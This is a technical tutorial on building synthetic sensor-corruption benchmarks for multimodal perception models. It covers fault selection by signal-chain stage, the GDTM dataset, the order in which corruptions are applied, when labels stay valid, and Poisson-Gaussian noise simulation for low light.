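# Building synthetic sensor-corruption benchmarks for multimodal perception

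## What a sensor-corruption benchmark is

A sensor-corruption benchmark measures how much worse a perception model performs when its input deteriorates. A perception model is a program, now usually a neural network, that uses sensor signals to identify nearby objects, where they are and how they move. The builder of the benchmark takes recordings made in good conditions, degrades them by a known procedure and a known amount, and runs the same model on both versions. This comparison is useful because good results on clean data are a poor guide to results on other data. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that accuracy often drops by as much as 30 to 40 per cent between clean and naturally degraded images.

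Many systems combine several modalities, or kinds of sensor signal, such as colour video, depth and sound. A fusion model merges these signals into one prediction. Testing a fusion model takes more care than testing an image classifier, but the basic test is the same.

### The benchmark as a function

That core fits on one line. A clean recording x with its label y, a corruption type c, a severity level s and a random seed r go in. A degraded recording comes out, with the label it had before:

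x′ = c(x, s, r), y′ = y

A label is the correct answer, such as a class name, a box around a car, or a position at every moment. The clean recordings and their labels form the base dataset. A corruption is a non-adversarial degradation that the builder applies to a recorded signal by a known procedure. Its severity level is a number that sets how strong it is, usually from 1 to 3 or 1 to 5.

The seed is the number that starts the random generator. Randomness is needed because real degradations vary even at a fixed strength. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) therefore gave each image its own fog pattern, so that no model's score would depend on a single pattern. Recording the seed lets another laboratory reproduce the same patterns.

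Two details of the formula cause trouble in practice. First, c includes every change to the file, intended or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. Second, y′ = y is an assumption that the builder has to check. An elastic transform stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, so the boxes drawn on the clean image no longer fit the objects. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that part of a detector's measured loss then comes from the misplaced boxes.

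### Why the scene stays fixed

A hypothetical rig has three nodes that together track a small vehicle. A node is a unit at one position that carries one or more sensors, and each node here has a colour camera, a depth sensor and a microphone. Suppose the model's average position error is 10 cm on the clean recordings and 25 cm after the builder adds synthetic motion blur to the camera streams. The vehicle, its path and the correct positions are the same in both runs, so the extra 15 cm can only come from the synthetic blur.

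It seems more natural to go out and record in bad weather. The trouble is that the weather is never the only thing that changes. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, went to unusual lengths here. They collected 4,006 annotated driving images in fog, rain, snow and at night, drove each route again in clear daylight, and matched the frames by GPS. Even so the viewpoints agree only approximately, and the traffic is whatever happened to be on the road that day. The camera also moved: it sat in front of the windshield for the clear and night drives and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Anyone who compares the rainy frames with the clear ones is also comparing glass with no glass. (Sakaridis and colleagues wanted the clear frames mainly as an aid to annotators and to training, for which approximate matches will do.)

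Recordings of bad weather are also scarce. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) reports 1.4 million frames recorded over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. About 5,500 of the labelled frames show clear weather and 1,000 show dense fog. The training and test regions are separate, which is good practice, but the foggy and clear frames still come from different drives. The paper also includes recordings from a fog chamber, where the experimenter controls the fog.

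Drenkow and colleagues use causal models to distinguish conditioning from intervention. Selecting the rainy recordings from a collection is conditioning, and it also selects for everything that tends to go with rain. Setting one variable by hand is an intervention, and it leaves that variable's causes unchanged. A synthetic corruption is an intervention on the recorded signal, made after the scene has played out.

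In the causal graph that Drenkow and colleagues draw, the environment influences which objects appear in the scene. Real rain slows traffic, makes the road reflect headlights, and brings out umbrellas. Rain that a program adds to a dry recording does none of this, so the benchmark measures only how this particular damage to the signal affects the model when all else is equal, which is narrower than how the model performs in real rain.

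Some real image pairs do keep the scene nearly fixed. Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled *WeatherProof*, a set of 174,000 images in which paired clear and degraded views share the same underlying scene and labels. They criticise ACDC's pairs for differences in scene structure, whereas their own pairs are close enough that they can attribute the gap in performance to the weather. But the ten label classes, such as tree, road, building and sky, are all static, so the dataset is of little use for testing tracking. It also doesn't isolate a single cause, because the humidity and temperature that bring rain often bring fog too, and many of the pairs contain both.

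Another option is to simulate the whole scene. *Adver-City* (2024), a dataset for vehicles that share their sensor data, uses the simulator CARLA to stage driving scenarios under eleven combinations of weather and time of day. A simulator gives complete control over traffic and weather, but it also replaces clean recordings with rendered ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) note the worry that results from such data may not generalise. Corrupting real recordings is a middle option, since the scene is real and only the damage is simulated.

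### Where along the signal chain the damage arises

The signal chain is the path from the scene to the stored file. Becker and colleagues divide it, for cameras, into four stages: the environment, the sensor and its optics, processing and compression, and transfer through the rest of the system. Each corruption imitates something that happens at one or more of these stages.

A camera at dusk in the rain receives little light, and falling drops scatter some of it. Drops on the lens bend the light that gets through. The camera uses a longer exposure because of the dark, so anything that moves blurs. The sensor still collects few photons, so their number varies noticeably at random, and its electronics add more noise. An oncoming headlight drives a patch of pixels to the largest value they can record, which is called sensor saturation. (Many published corruption lists use "saturation" or "saturate"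 to mean the vividness of colours instead.) The camera's software then smooths away noise along with some detail, and compression removes more detail.

The same five words mean different things for other sensors. The taxonomy of Becker and colleagues covers only cameras, but its stages apply fairly well to other sensors too.

| Degradation | Colour camera | Depth sensor | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
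| Noise | Sensor: random photon counts, electronics | Sensor: jitter in the measured distance, worse when little light returns | Environment: other sound sources. Sensor: electronic hiss |
| Low light | Environment: fewer photons, so noise is a larger share of the signal | Hurts stereo cameras. Sensors that emit their own light hardly need daylight, and strong sun can disturb them | No effect |
| Blur | Optics (defocus), exposure (motion), processing (smoothing) | Sensor: near and far distances mix at the edges of objects | No direct equivalent; reverberation smears sound in time |
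| Rain | Environment: streaks and haze. Optics: drops on the lens | Environment: drops reflect or scatter the emitted light, giving false near points and gaps | Environment: the sound of rain. Housing: impacts of drops |
| Sensor saturation | Sensor: clipped highlights | Sensor: strong reflections or sunlight leave wrong or missing distances | Sensor and electronics: clipped peaks in loud sound |

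The stage matters because kinds of damage that look alike can behave differently. Defocus depends on how far away an object is. Motion blur depends on how the object and the camera move during the exposure, whereas smoothing by the camera's software is often the same across the frame. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector can withstand a benchmark's standard Gaussian blur and still fail under real defocus or motion blur.

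### Attacks and missing sensors

Two neighbouring kinds of test are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the adversarial attack, in which someone searches for a small change to the input that makes a given model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two expressions. Corruption robustness is an average over a set of corruptions,

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

the probability that model f still gives the right answer, averaged over the corruptions c. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

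min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is any addition to the input smaller than a budget b. The attacker tailors δ to the model. Rain has no access to the model, and this has a practical consequence: a builder can make one set of corrupted files and test every model on it, while an attack normally has to be worked out afresh for each one. Kar and colleagues argue that most real failures come from natural changes and few from attacks. That seems right for a camera on a pole in the rain, though it says nothing about a system that somebody has a motive to fool.

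Sensor corruption is also a different problem from a missing sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), which concerns a fusion model for driving, evaluates the two separately. It tests the model with camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), with lidar alone and with the camera alone, and then with both sensors present but their data corrupted. Software can usually detect that a stream is missing, and the model can then fall back on the remaining data. A corrupted stream still arrives on time and in the right format, so the model has to infer from its content that it is less reliable.

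The line between a missing sensor and a corrupted one is blurry. *RobustA* (2025), a benchmark for detecting violence in video with sound, includes random audio dropout among its corruptions. A camera with mud covering its lens still produces a valid image file, but the file shows nothing of the scene. A workable rule is to call the sensor missing when the system registers that the data are absent, and corrupted when the system receives the data as if they were good.

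### From ImageNet-C to combined sensors

Speech researchers got there first: Hendrycks and Dietterich cite collections of noisy test speech from 2000 onwards. For images there were scattered studies of noise and blur, each with its own choice of damage. Their contribution in 2019 was a fixed set that everyone could share. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruption types to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at five severity levels each, which makes 75 variants. The types fall into four families:

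- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression

The families group corruptions more by appearance than by cause. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as discrete photons, while impulse noise can come from bit errors in the digital signal, later in the imaging process. Researchers were to train models on clean images and use the corruptions only for testing, so that the score would reflect damage the models had not seen in training. In the first results, the error on clean images fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet to 23.9 per cent for the later ResNet-50, but the additional error caused by corruption hardly changed.

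Later work extended the method to other kinds of data. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) introduced two video datasets, Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, and found that remedies from image models, such as training with noise, may not work for video. For 3D object detection in driving, the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which were made by applying a set of 27 corruptions to three public datasets. Researchers still test on the first two, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). *MultiCorrupt* (2024) added a tool that corrupts the lidar and camera data of nuScenes at several severity levels. For speech recognition, *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) provides 114 test scenarios.

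*AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupts video and sound at the same time, in 15 ways and at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the accuracy of CAV-MAE, one of the better models tested, fell from about 65 to 36 per cent on clips from VGGSound, a collection of everyday sounds with video. The abstract of *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) notes that very few driving datasets allow controlled, reproducible degradation across several kinds of sensor.

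### What a single-image benchmark leaves out

ImageNet-C treats each picture as a standalone 2D image, with no earlier or later frames. This simplification is reasonable for classifying photographs, but it fails in several ways on the three-node rig.

Kar and colleagues object that the usual 2D corruptions ignore distance, blurring near and far objects equally, whereas real fog thickens with distance and a moving camera blurs the foreground more than the background. Their method corrects this by using a depth value for each pixel. The correction matters more when a depth sensor records the same scene, because an image whose fog ignores distance then contradicts the depth data.

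A video benchmark also has to specify how each corruption behaves over time. If a builder corrupts each frame separately, with a fresh seed each time, raindrops on the lens jump to new positions about thirty times a second. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set of short sequences, ImageNet-P, but they made each one from a single still photograph, so nothing in the scene moves by itself. A tracker relies on continuity between frames, so flickering corruption may be easier or harder for it than steady corruption, and a single-image score doesn't measure that difference. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), which uses video from a pair of cameras, specifies for each of its 20 corruptions what persists over time and what the two cameras share. Frost stays on a lens but differs between left and right, a change of brightness affects both views, and snowflakes follow paths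 through three-dimensional space.

Some faults cannot be reproduced in a single image because they lie in the relation between sensors, and each sensor's data is flawless when viewed alone. *SB-BEVFusion* reports *MultiCorrupt* tests that include spatial misalignment, where the assumed position of one sensor relative to another is wrong, and temporal misalignment, where their clocks are out of sync.

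The largest omission is probably faults that share a cause. Rain over a rig reaches its three cameras, three depth sensors and three microphones within moments, so a fusion model that copes with any single fault by relying on the other sensors may have only degraded sensors to rely on. Maharana and colleagues compared their benchmark with seven earlier ones, of which only one corrupted two modalities at the same time and none did so in a correlated way. The paired corruptions in their own benchmark are correlated to varying degrees. Rain in the picture and the noise of rain in the sound share a cause, while Gaussian noise in both shares little beyond the name and the severity level. Testing one fault at a time also persists outside vision and sound. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark with ten modes of sensor failure, perturbs a single sensor in each test and leaves correlated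 failures to future versions.

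## Choosing the faults, the recordings and the order of operations

Before writing any corruption code, a builder should settle which decision the results will inform. A team choosing between two fusion models needs faults that might affect them differently, and it must run both models on exactly the same files. A team checking a new release of a model it already uses needs a narrower list, limited to the faults its system has encountered in service. It should keep that list the same across releases so that a worse score can be attributed to the model rather than the test.

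Finding the severity at which a program fails takes a search rather than a few fixed levels. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tested programs that estimate a camera's path from its images. It set an error limit of 1.5 m and repeatedly halved the interval of fog visibility in which a program first exceeded that limit. For ORB-SLAM3, on driving video converted to a foggy night, the error was 0.30 m at a visibility of 24 m and 28.26 m at 21 m. The paper's fixed levels of 50 m and 20 m had shown only a pass and a failure. This method assumes that error rises with severity, but with simulated dirt on the lens, ORB-SLAM3 did slightly better at the severe level than at the light one, so a few test points across the whole range should come before the search.

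### Deriving the faults from the place of use

Most published fault lists were made for photographs or driving, and they may not suit other sites. Under the fog formula that Hefny and colleagues use, fog with a visibility of 100 m removes about 86 per cent of an object's contrast at 50 m, but only 11 per cent at 3 m. Fog therefore matters a great deal to a car but very little to cameras around a small yard. It is better to build the list by following the signal chain at the site and asking what has gone wrong, or plausibly could, at each stage.

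The taxonomy of Becker and colleagues helps in choosing faults. It tags each fault with its cause, which is one of the four stages of the camera's signal chain, and its visible effect, such as noise, blur or obstruction. There are eleven effects, and the combinations of cause and effect form twelve groups. Becker and colleagues sorted three published collections this way. One is an extended ImageNet-C list of 19 corruptions, five of which are blurs that belong in a single group. A plain average over that list gives blur more than a quarter of the weight, whether or not blur is common at the site.

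Sorting the faults by stage also reveals gaps. Neither the ImageNet-C list nor the second collection, 24 distortions from research on image quality, includes any transfer-stage faults. Only the third, a set of real camera failures, covers that stage, with synchronisation errors, broken sensors, memory faults and faulty cabling. Some faults fit two stages, and Becker and colleagues treat such assignments as a convention. They list darkening under both the environment and the camera's processing. A builder should split that entry in two, because dusk makes noise more prominent, while a wrong brightness setting in software does not necessarily do so.

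Audio faults can be sorted by origin in the same way. Of the five in *RobustA*, overlaid sound and reverberation arise in the environment, while bit errors and random dropout arise in transfer. The fifth, pitch shift, is hard to place. None of the five clearly arises in the microphone, as clipping or electronic hiss would. For cars with cameras and lidar, *MSC-Bench* (2025) defines 16 types of corruption, some of which are pairs, such as a camera crash together with crosstalk in the lidar. Pairs that one event could produce deserve priority over pairs like this one, whose faults have no obvious common cause and would mostly coincide by chance.

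### GDTM and the check of the base recordings

The running example borrows its layout from a real dataset. Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GDTM*, recorded remote-controlled cars on an indoor track of 3 × 3.6 m, with three sensor nodes around it. Each node carried four main instruments:

- a lidar camera, which recorded colour at 1920 × 1080 pixels and depth at 640 × 480, both at 15 frames per second
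- a stereo camera, which delivered left and right images and a computed depth map, also at 15 frames per second
- a millimetre-wave radar, recorded 4 times per second
- an array of four microphones, sampled at 16 kHz

The correct positions come from OptiTrack, a motion-capture system whose six infrared cameras track reflective balls on the cars and the nodes. It gives position and orientation to the millimetre. The dataset has 460 minutes of recordings in good light and 180 in poor light, with many placements of the nodes.

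The good-light minutes are the natural base dataset, but even they contain some noise. The squares of independent noise levels add, so adding noise of 0.02 (on a scale where white is 1) to existing noise of 0.02 gives 0.028, while adding 0.10 gives 0.102. The existing noise therefore distorts the mildest corruption levels but hardly affects the strongest. Measuring how much still background pixels vary over time gives an estimate of the existing noise, though compression can hide some of that variation.

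Compression is the next thing to check. The *Dataset Repository of GDTM* lists the lidar camera's colour and depth streams as mp4 files, a format that usually holds lossy video. The loss may be harmless in a colour image, but in a depth map it can blend near and far values at the edge of an object, creating distances that the sensor never measured. The sound is in FLAC, which is lossless.

The camera's software also alters the colour images before they reach the disk. It usually removes some noise and applies a tone curve, so pixel values are no longer proportional to the light received. *Designing a Practical Degradation Model for Deep Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2021) describes a method that approximately reverses the camera's processing, adds noise to the resulting raw image, and then reapplies the processing. Reversing the processing can't recover highlights that were already clipped,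 so a builder should check for large white patches before choosing a recording.

GDTM's preparation scripts align all streams to 15 samples per second and fill in missing values, so the prepared files can contain frames that no sensor recorded. If a filled-in frame is a copy and the builder adds fresh noise to it, the model gets two independent noisy views of the same instant, which is easier than the real situation. Corrupting each stream before alignment avoids this. The nodes synchronised their clocks over Wi-Fi. A car moving at 1 m/s covers 1 cm during a 10 ms offset, which is negligible beside an error of 10 cm, but the 6.7 cm it covers during an offset of one whole frame (67 ms) is not.

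Simulating rain and some kinds of blur requires the depth at each pixel. Hefny and colleagues use the dataset's own depth maps where they exist, then depth computed from stereo pairs, and estimate depth from single images only when neither is available. A depth map from a separate sensor must be aligned with the colour image, which requires the position and lens parameters of both the sensor and the camera. GDTM's metadata include the position T and rotation R of every node, so a point p on the track has coordinates R(p − T) relative to the node. The metadata also mark the valid stretches of each session, which exclude periods when a car was stuck or had a flat battery.

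Simulation can supply recordings where no suitable ones exist. *SenseWeather* (2026) built five sites in the simulator AirSim because aligned multimodal recordings with clean counterparts are hard to collect. For a builder who has real recordings of the task, running the checks above is probably less work than building a convincing simulation.

### Why the order matters

Several faults often act on one image together, and their joint effect can exceed the sum of the parts. At the severe level in Hefny and colleagues' tests, rain raised ORB-SLAM3's error by 4.1 cm and lens dirt by 0.1 cm, but the two together raised it by 6.0 cm. A builder who combines faults has to choose an order, and a different order gives a different image. The sensible default is the order of the signal chain. For a vehicle with a lit lamp, driving in the rain, that means:

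1. Rain. Streaks and haze are part of the light that reaches the camera.
2. Blur. The optics and the exposure blur the whole scene, falling drops included.
3. Noise. The sensor counts photons after the light has passed through the lens, so real blur never smooths this noise.
4. Clipping. Sensor saturation limits the signal with its noise included.
5. Compression. The encoder works on the finished picture and spends part of its data on the noise.

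The first four steps belong in linear light, and the camera's tone curve comes between clipping and compression.

Suppose the builder adds noise before blur. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and averaging cancels independent noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the weights wᵢ sum to one, the noise that remains is

σ′ = σ · √(Σ wᵢ²)

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, applied after the noise, multiplies the noise's standard deviation by about 0.14. Noise of 0.10 shrinks to 0.014, and the remainder forms soft blotches instead of grain. The file is still named "severe noise", but good results on such files are very little evidence that a model can handle noise.

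Clipping too early does similar damage. If a lamp is one pixel wide and 20 times brighter than the sensor's maximum, and motion blur spreads its light evenly over 10 pixels, each pixel receives twice the maximum and the camera records a white streak. If clipping comes first, the lamp's brightness is cut to the maximum before the blur spreads it, so each pixel receives only a tenth of the maximum and the streak is a dim grey.

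Published pipelines differ in the order in which they apply corruptions. *CURE* (2026) applies blur, noise and then JPEG compression to match how images form, and *Restoring Images with Unknown Degradation Factors* (2019) applies haze, rain streaks, motion blur and then JPEG for the same reason. *UniRestorer* (2024) adds low light, blur and noise first, then rain, snow and haze. Adding smooth haze to a noisy image fades the noise along with the scene, which wouldn't happen with a real sensor. *UniRestorer* produces training data for image restoration, where variety may matter more than physical order, but the same order would bias a benchmark's results. An example configuration from Hefny and colleagues lists lens dirt before rain, and if the software follows that order, it draws the rain streaks on top of the dirt.

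Resizing belongs in the sequence as well. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) points out that blurring and then shrinking an image represents a different physical process from shrinking and then blurring it. Many models shrink their input, which averages away much of the noise added at full resolution. Corruptions should therefore be applied to the frame at its recorded size, before the model resizes it. Becker and colleagues ask anyone who chains degradations to state the order, without which nobody else can reproduce the files.

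### When a label stops being valid

A position label stays correct when the image is corrupted, because the vehicle is still where the motion-capture system measured it. But if the frame is black, no model can infer the position from it, and the error only measures how well the model guesses.

One model's failure is weak evidence that a label has become invalid. In GDTM's poor-light recordings, the camera-only version of one fusion model had average errors of 117, 119 and 116 cm in three placements of the nodes. This is close to guessing, since always answering with the centre of the track would give an average error of about 127 cm if the car were equally likely to be anywhere. But a second camera-only model, which Jeong and colleagues tested on the same recordings, had errors of 115, 46 and 33 cm, so the car was still detectable in at least two of the placements.

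With several sensors, the label remains usable as long as at least one of them still detects the object. In one placement, the first model had an error of 16 cm in poor light with all its sensors. When Jeong and colleagues set every contribution except the radar's motion signal to zero, the error was 17 cm, so nearly all the accuracy came from that signal. A rig without radar may not be as accurate. Memory also matters, since a tracker can estimate a vehicle's position through half a second of darkness by assuming that it keeps moving as before, but not through ten seconds.

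The builder can find the doubtful cases by projecting the vehicle's known position into each camera image and comparing its brightness with that of its surroundings, relative to the noise. The equivalent measure for depth is the number of valid distance readings on the vehicle, and for sound it is the signal-to-noise ratio. For frames below a threshold, people watch the degraded clip without seeing the clean version and click on the vehicle. If their clicks are no more accurate than chance, the builder flags the label for that sensor. The builder can also train a model on exactly this corruption. If the model finds the vehicle, the information is still there even if people missed it, though a failure doesn't prove that the information is lost.

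Flagged frames should stay in the benchmark but be scored separately. A fault that blinds every camera is worth reporting, but it does little to show which model is better. The label for a delayed frame should match the moment for which the system must give a position, not the earlier moment the frame shows.

### Specification of the example rig

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted this kind of data in *ADMN*, where they adopted the multi-node localisation approach of Jeong and colleagues and added Gaussian noise of varying strength to each modality. The example rig keeps GDTM's three nodes but moves them outdoors, drops the radar and the stereo camera, and bases its faults on conditions at the site. All values in the specification are illustrative.

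| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose between two fusion models that track one small vehicle |
| Place of use | Open courtyard, 5 × 6 m, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
| Nodes | Three, on poles at the edge, with partly overlapping views |
| Colour camera | One per node, 1920 × 1080 pixels, 15 frames per second |
| Depth camera | One per node, with its own infrared light, 640 × 480 pixels, 15 frames per second |
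| Microphones | One array of four per node, 16 kHz, lossless files |
| Clocks | Network synchronisation, measured offset below 10 ms |
| Correct positions | Motion capture at 120 measurements per second, matched to the frame times |
| Base dataset | 60 minutes, dry and overcast, vehicle speed up to 1 m/s, lossless colour and depth |
| Clean result | Average position error of 10 cm |
| Environmental faults | Low light, rain, background sound |
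| Sensor and optical faults | Defocus, motion blur, camera noise, sensor saturation, depth noise and gaps, microphone clipping |
| Processing faults | Video compression |
| Transfer faults | Dropped frames, clock offset, audio dropout |
| Combined case | Rain, blur, noise, clipping, compression, in that order |
| Severity | Clean, plus levels 1 to 3 |
| Noise seed | Computed from recording, node, sensor and frame number, never from the severity level |
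| Controls | The untouched files, and the same files after a pass through the software with every fault off |
| Labels | Unchanged, with a flag for each sensor and frame in which the vehicle is imperceptible |

The seed rule adapts one from *DISTRACT* (2026), which computes the noise for each frame from the video and the frame number alone. The same random pattern appears at every level and only its strength changes, so differences between levels can't come from different random patterns. The adapted rule also uses the node and sensor, so that the three cameras don't receive identical noise, which a fusion model might exploit. Rain needs a common seed for all three nodes because the same shower falls on each.

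## Simulating low light, noise and saturation in cameras

Low light, camera noise and sensor saturation all come from the same process, although the example rig's specification lists them as separate faults. A pixel records a noisy value when it receives very little light, and its maximum value when it receives too much. A builder who simulates one exposure, from the light to the stored number, can produce all three faults by changing a few settings.

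### From photons to pixel values

During an exposure, light frees electrons in each pixel in proportion to the amount of light that hits it. The pixel's circuits turn the collected charge into a voltage, an amplifier multiplies it by a gain (which photographers set as the ISO number), and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. These numbers make up the raw image and, apart from noise, are still proportional to the light.

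The camera's software then prepares the image for viewing. It multiplies the red and blue channels so that white objects look white. It also applies a tone curve, which gives dark tones a larger share of the available pixel values, because people see small differences better in the dark parts of a picture. A common approximation of the curve is

v = L^(1/2.2)

where L is the linear light and v the pixel value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel halfway up the scale, with v = 0.5, received only about 22 per cent as much light as a white one.

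*NeRF in the Dark* (2021) points out that each of these processing steps distorts the noise. The noise still follows simple rules in the raw image, so simulations should add it there, or at the earliest processing stage the files allow.

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Photons arrive independently of one another, so the number that a pixel catches varies between exposures even under constant light. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects λ electrons on average is therefore typically off by √λ. This is shot noise, and even a perfect sensor has it. The electronics add read noise, whose size doesn't depend on the light and which the model treats as Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Together they give

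y = g · (n + r), with n ~ Poisson(λ) and r ~ N(0, σ²)

where y is the raw value and g the gain. The two variances add, so the signal-to-noise ratio (here a plain ratio, not decibels) is

SNR = λ / √(λ + σ²)

The gain drops out because it multiplies signal and noise alike.

A pixel that collects 1,000 electrons with read noise of 5 electrons has an SNR of 1,000 / √1,025, or about 31. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 10 electrons and its SNR falls to 10 / √35, or about 1.7. Raising the gain a hundredfold restores the original brightness but leaves the SNR at 1.7. These quantities are realistic. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* that an ordinary sensor generally needs about 1,000 photons per pixel for a photograph, and that moonlight supplies about 10.

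Many simulations replace the Poisson draw with a Gaussian one whose variance increases linearly with brightness. *MSSIDD* (2024), a benchmark for denoising images from several sensors, uses this form and ties both noise parameters to the ISO setting. The approximation is accurate when a pixel collects hundreds of electrons but not when it collects two or three, because a real count is a whole number that can't fall below zero.

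Wei and colleagues extend the model for very dark scenes:

y = g · n + r + w + q

Here r is the read noise as it appears after the gain, w is row noise and q is rounding error.

- **Read noise** has more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts. Wei and colleagues use the Tukey lambda distribution instead, a family whose shape parameter makes the tails heavier.
- **Colour bias** is an average offset in the read noise, caused by electrons that heat releases in the dark. It differs between colour channels, so a large gain turns it into a visible tint.
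- **Row noise** is one random offset for all the pixels in a row, and it produces horizontal stripes. It survives averaging better than other noise. Averaging a patch of 10 × 10 pixels reduces independent noise tenfold but row noise only about threefold, because the patch contains just ten separate offsets.
- **Rounding error** is spread evenly over one step of the converter.

Another term is fixed-pattern noise, which arises because some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others. Unlike shot noise, this pattern stays the same from frame to frame. Wei and colleagues leave it out and assume a uniform response, because newer cameras come close to one. The omission matters little in the dark, where a 1 per cent variation changes a signal of 10 electrons by only 0.1 electrons. At 10,000 electrons, the same variation amounts to 100 electrons, which is as large as the shot noise.

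### Applying the model to 8-bit images

A base dataset usually holds processed 8-bit images, so the builder has to get back to something like linear light first. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Undo the tone curve: L = v^2.2 for each colour channel.
2. Scale the light: λ = L · E / k, where E is the number of electrons in a white pixel of the clean recording and k is the dimming factor.
3. Draw the electron count from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and add read noise and, for very dark scenes, row noise.
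4. Multiply by the gain, divide by E, and clip everything outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Restore the tone curve and round to 8 bits.

If the builder knows the camera's white-balance multipliers, they should divide them out after step 1 and reapply them before step 5. Otherwise the red and blue channels get too little noise.

Suppose that white corresponds to 4,600 electrons (an illustrative value). A pixel with v = 0.5, or 128 on the 8-bit scale, then has 1,000 electrons. Dimming by a factor of 100 leaves 10 electrons, and noise typically shifts this by 6 in either direction. Without amplification, the pixel ends up between about 10 and 19 on the 8-bit scale, compared with a noise-free value of 16. With a gain of 100, it ends up between about 85 and 157, compared with a noise-free value of 128. Both ranges extend further below the noise-free value than above it because the tone curve is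 steeper at low values.

The specification requires the same random pattern at every severity level. A fixed seed alone may not ensure this with Poisson noise, since the number of random draws many generators use varies with the mean. The builder can instead draw one uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, reuse it at every severity level, and take the electron count at that quantile of the pixel's Poisson distribution.

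Step 1 is the weakest part because the true tone curve is rarely known. *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* (2023) uses an exponent of 2.4 and a separate tone-mapping curve. *Learn to See Faster* (2022) converts JPEG photographs into approximate raw images with a trained network, then applies an exponent of 3, chosen to match the brightness distribution of its own camera. Dimming the light by a factor of 100 without amplification lowers white to 31 on the 8-bit scale with an exponent of 2.2, to 37 with 2.4 and to 55 with 3. Brightening is even riskier, and *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) reports a very large difference between images brightened through two different gamma functions.

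Reversing the gamma curve does not turn a processed image back into a raw one. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) fitted statistical models to the noise in processed photographs and tested whether reversing the curve first would help. It brought no clear improvement, and when the exponent could change during training, it fell from 2.2 to 1.2, which is close to no correction. Other processing steps had evidently changed the noise as well. Adding new noise in linear light can still make sense, but the noise already in the file won't follow the Poisson-Gaussian model.

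The builder can avoid guessing the response curve by photographing a chart of grey patches with known reflectance, using the rig's own cameras at fixed settings, and fitting the curve to the result. Without a chart, it is worth running the benchmark with two plausible exponents and checking that the models rank in the same order with both.

At mild levels, the builder also has to allow for the noise already in the file. If the builder halves the light on a pixel with 1,000 electrons and then adds the full shot noise for the dimmer signal, the SNR is about 18, ignoring read noise, while a real exposure would have about 22. To correct this, the builder can measure the old noise after dimming and subtract its variance from the variance to be added.

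### What the common shortcuts do instead

The simplest way to darken an image is to divide its pixel values. With a tone curve of the form above, this gives every pixel the right relative brightness, but dividing pixel values by 100 corresponds to dividing the light by about 25,000. It also adds no noise, so the result looks like a well-lit photograph that has been dimmed.

Another shortcut is to raise each pixel value to a power. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) darkens street scenes this way, with exponents of 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0, and adds Gaussian noise of increasing strength. Raising values to a power increases the contrast instead of reducing the light. In the comparison with real dimming, the two columns on the right agree only for a mid-grey pixel.

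| Original pixel value | Light reduced to about 1/21 | Pixel value raised to the power 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (white) | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 (shadow) | 0.025 | 0.001 |

White pixels keep their value, but shadows round to zero on the 8-bit scale, and any object in them disappears. Cheng and Li tested a model that labels every pixel, measuring accuracy as the average overlap with the correct regions. Accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 73, 48 and 26 per cent at the three levels, and for one of the 19 classes it fell from 88 per cent to 0. Some of that loss may come from erased shadow detail that a real camera in dim light would have recorded, though with noise.

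Adding Gaussian noise of constant strength to the pixel values is less crude than it looks. In linear light, shot noise grows with the square root of the brightness, but the tone curve compresses bright tones at almost the same rate. For a white pixel with E electrons, the standard deviation of the shot noise after the curve is about

v^(−0.1) / (2.2 · √E)

After encoding with a gamma of 2.2, the standard deviation of shot noise changes by only a quarter between pixel values of v = 0.1 and v = 1. In a well-lit picture, adding noise with a constant standard deviation to the encoded image therefore approximates shot noise fairly well. This fails in the dark, where read noise matters, because the gamma curve amplifies read noise about 16 times more at v = 0.1 than at white (v = 1).

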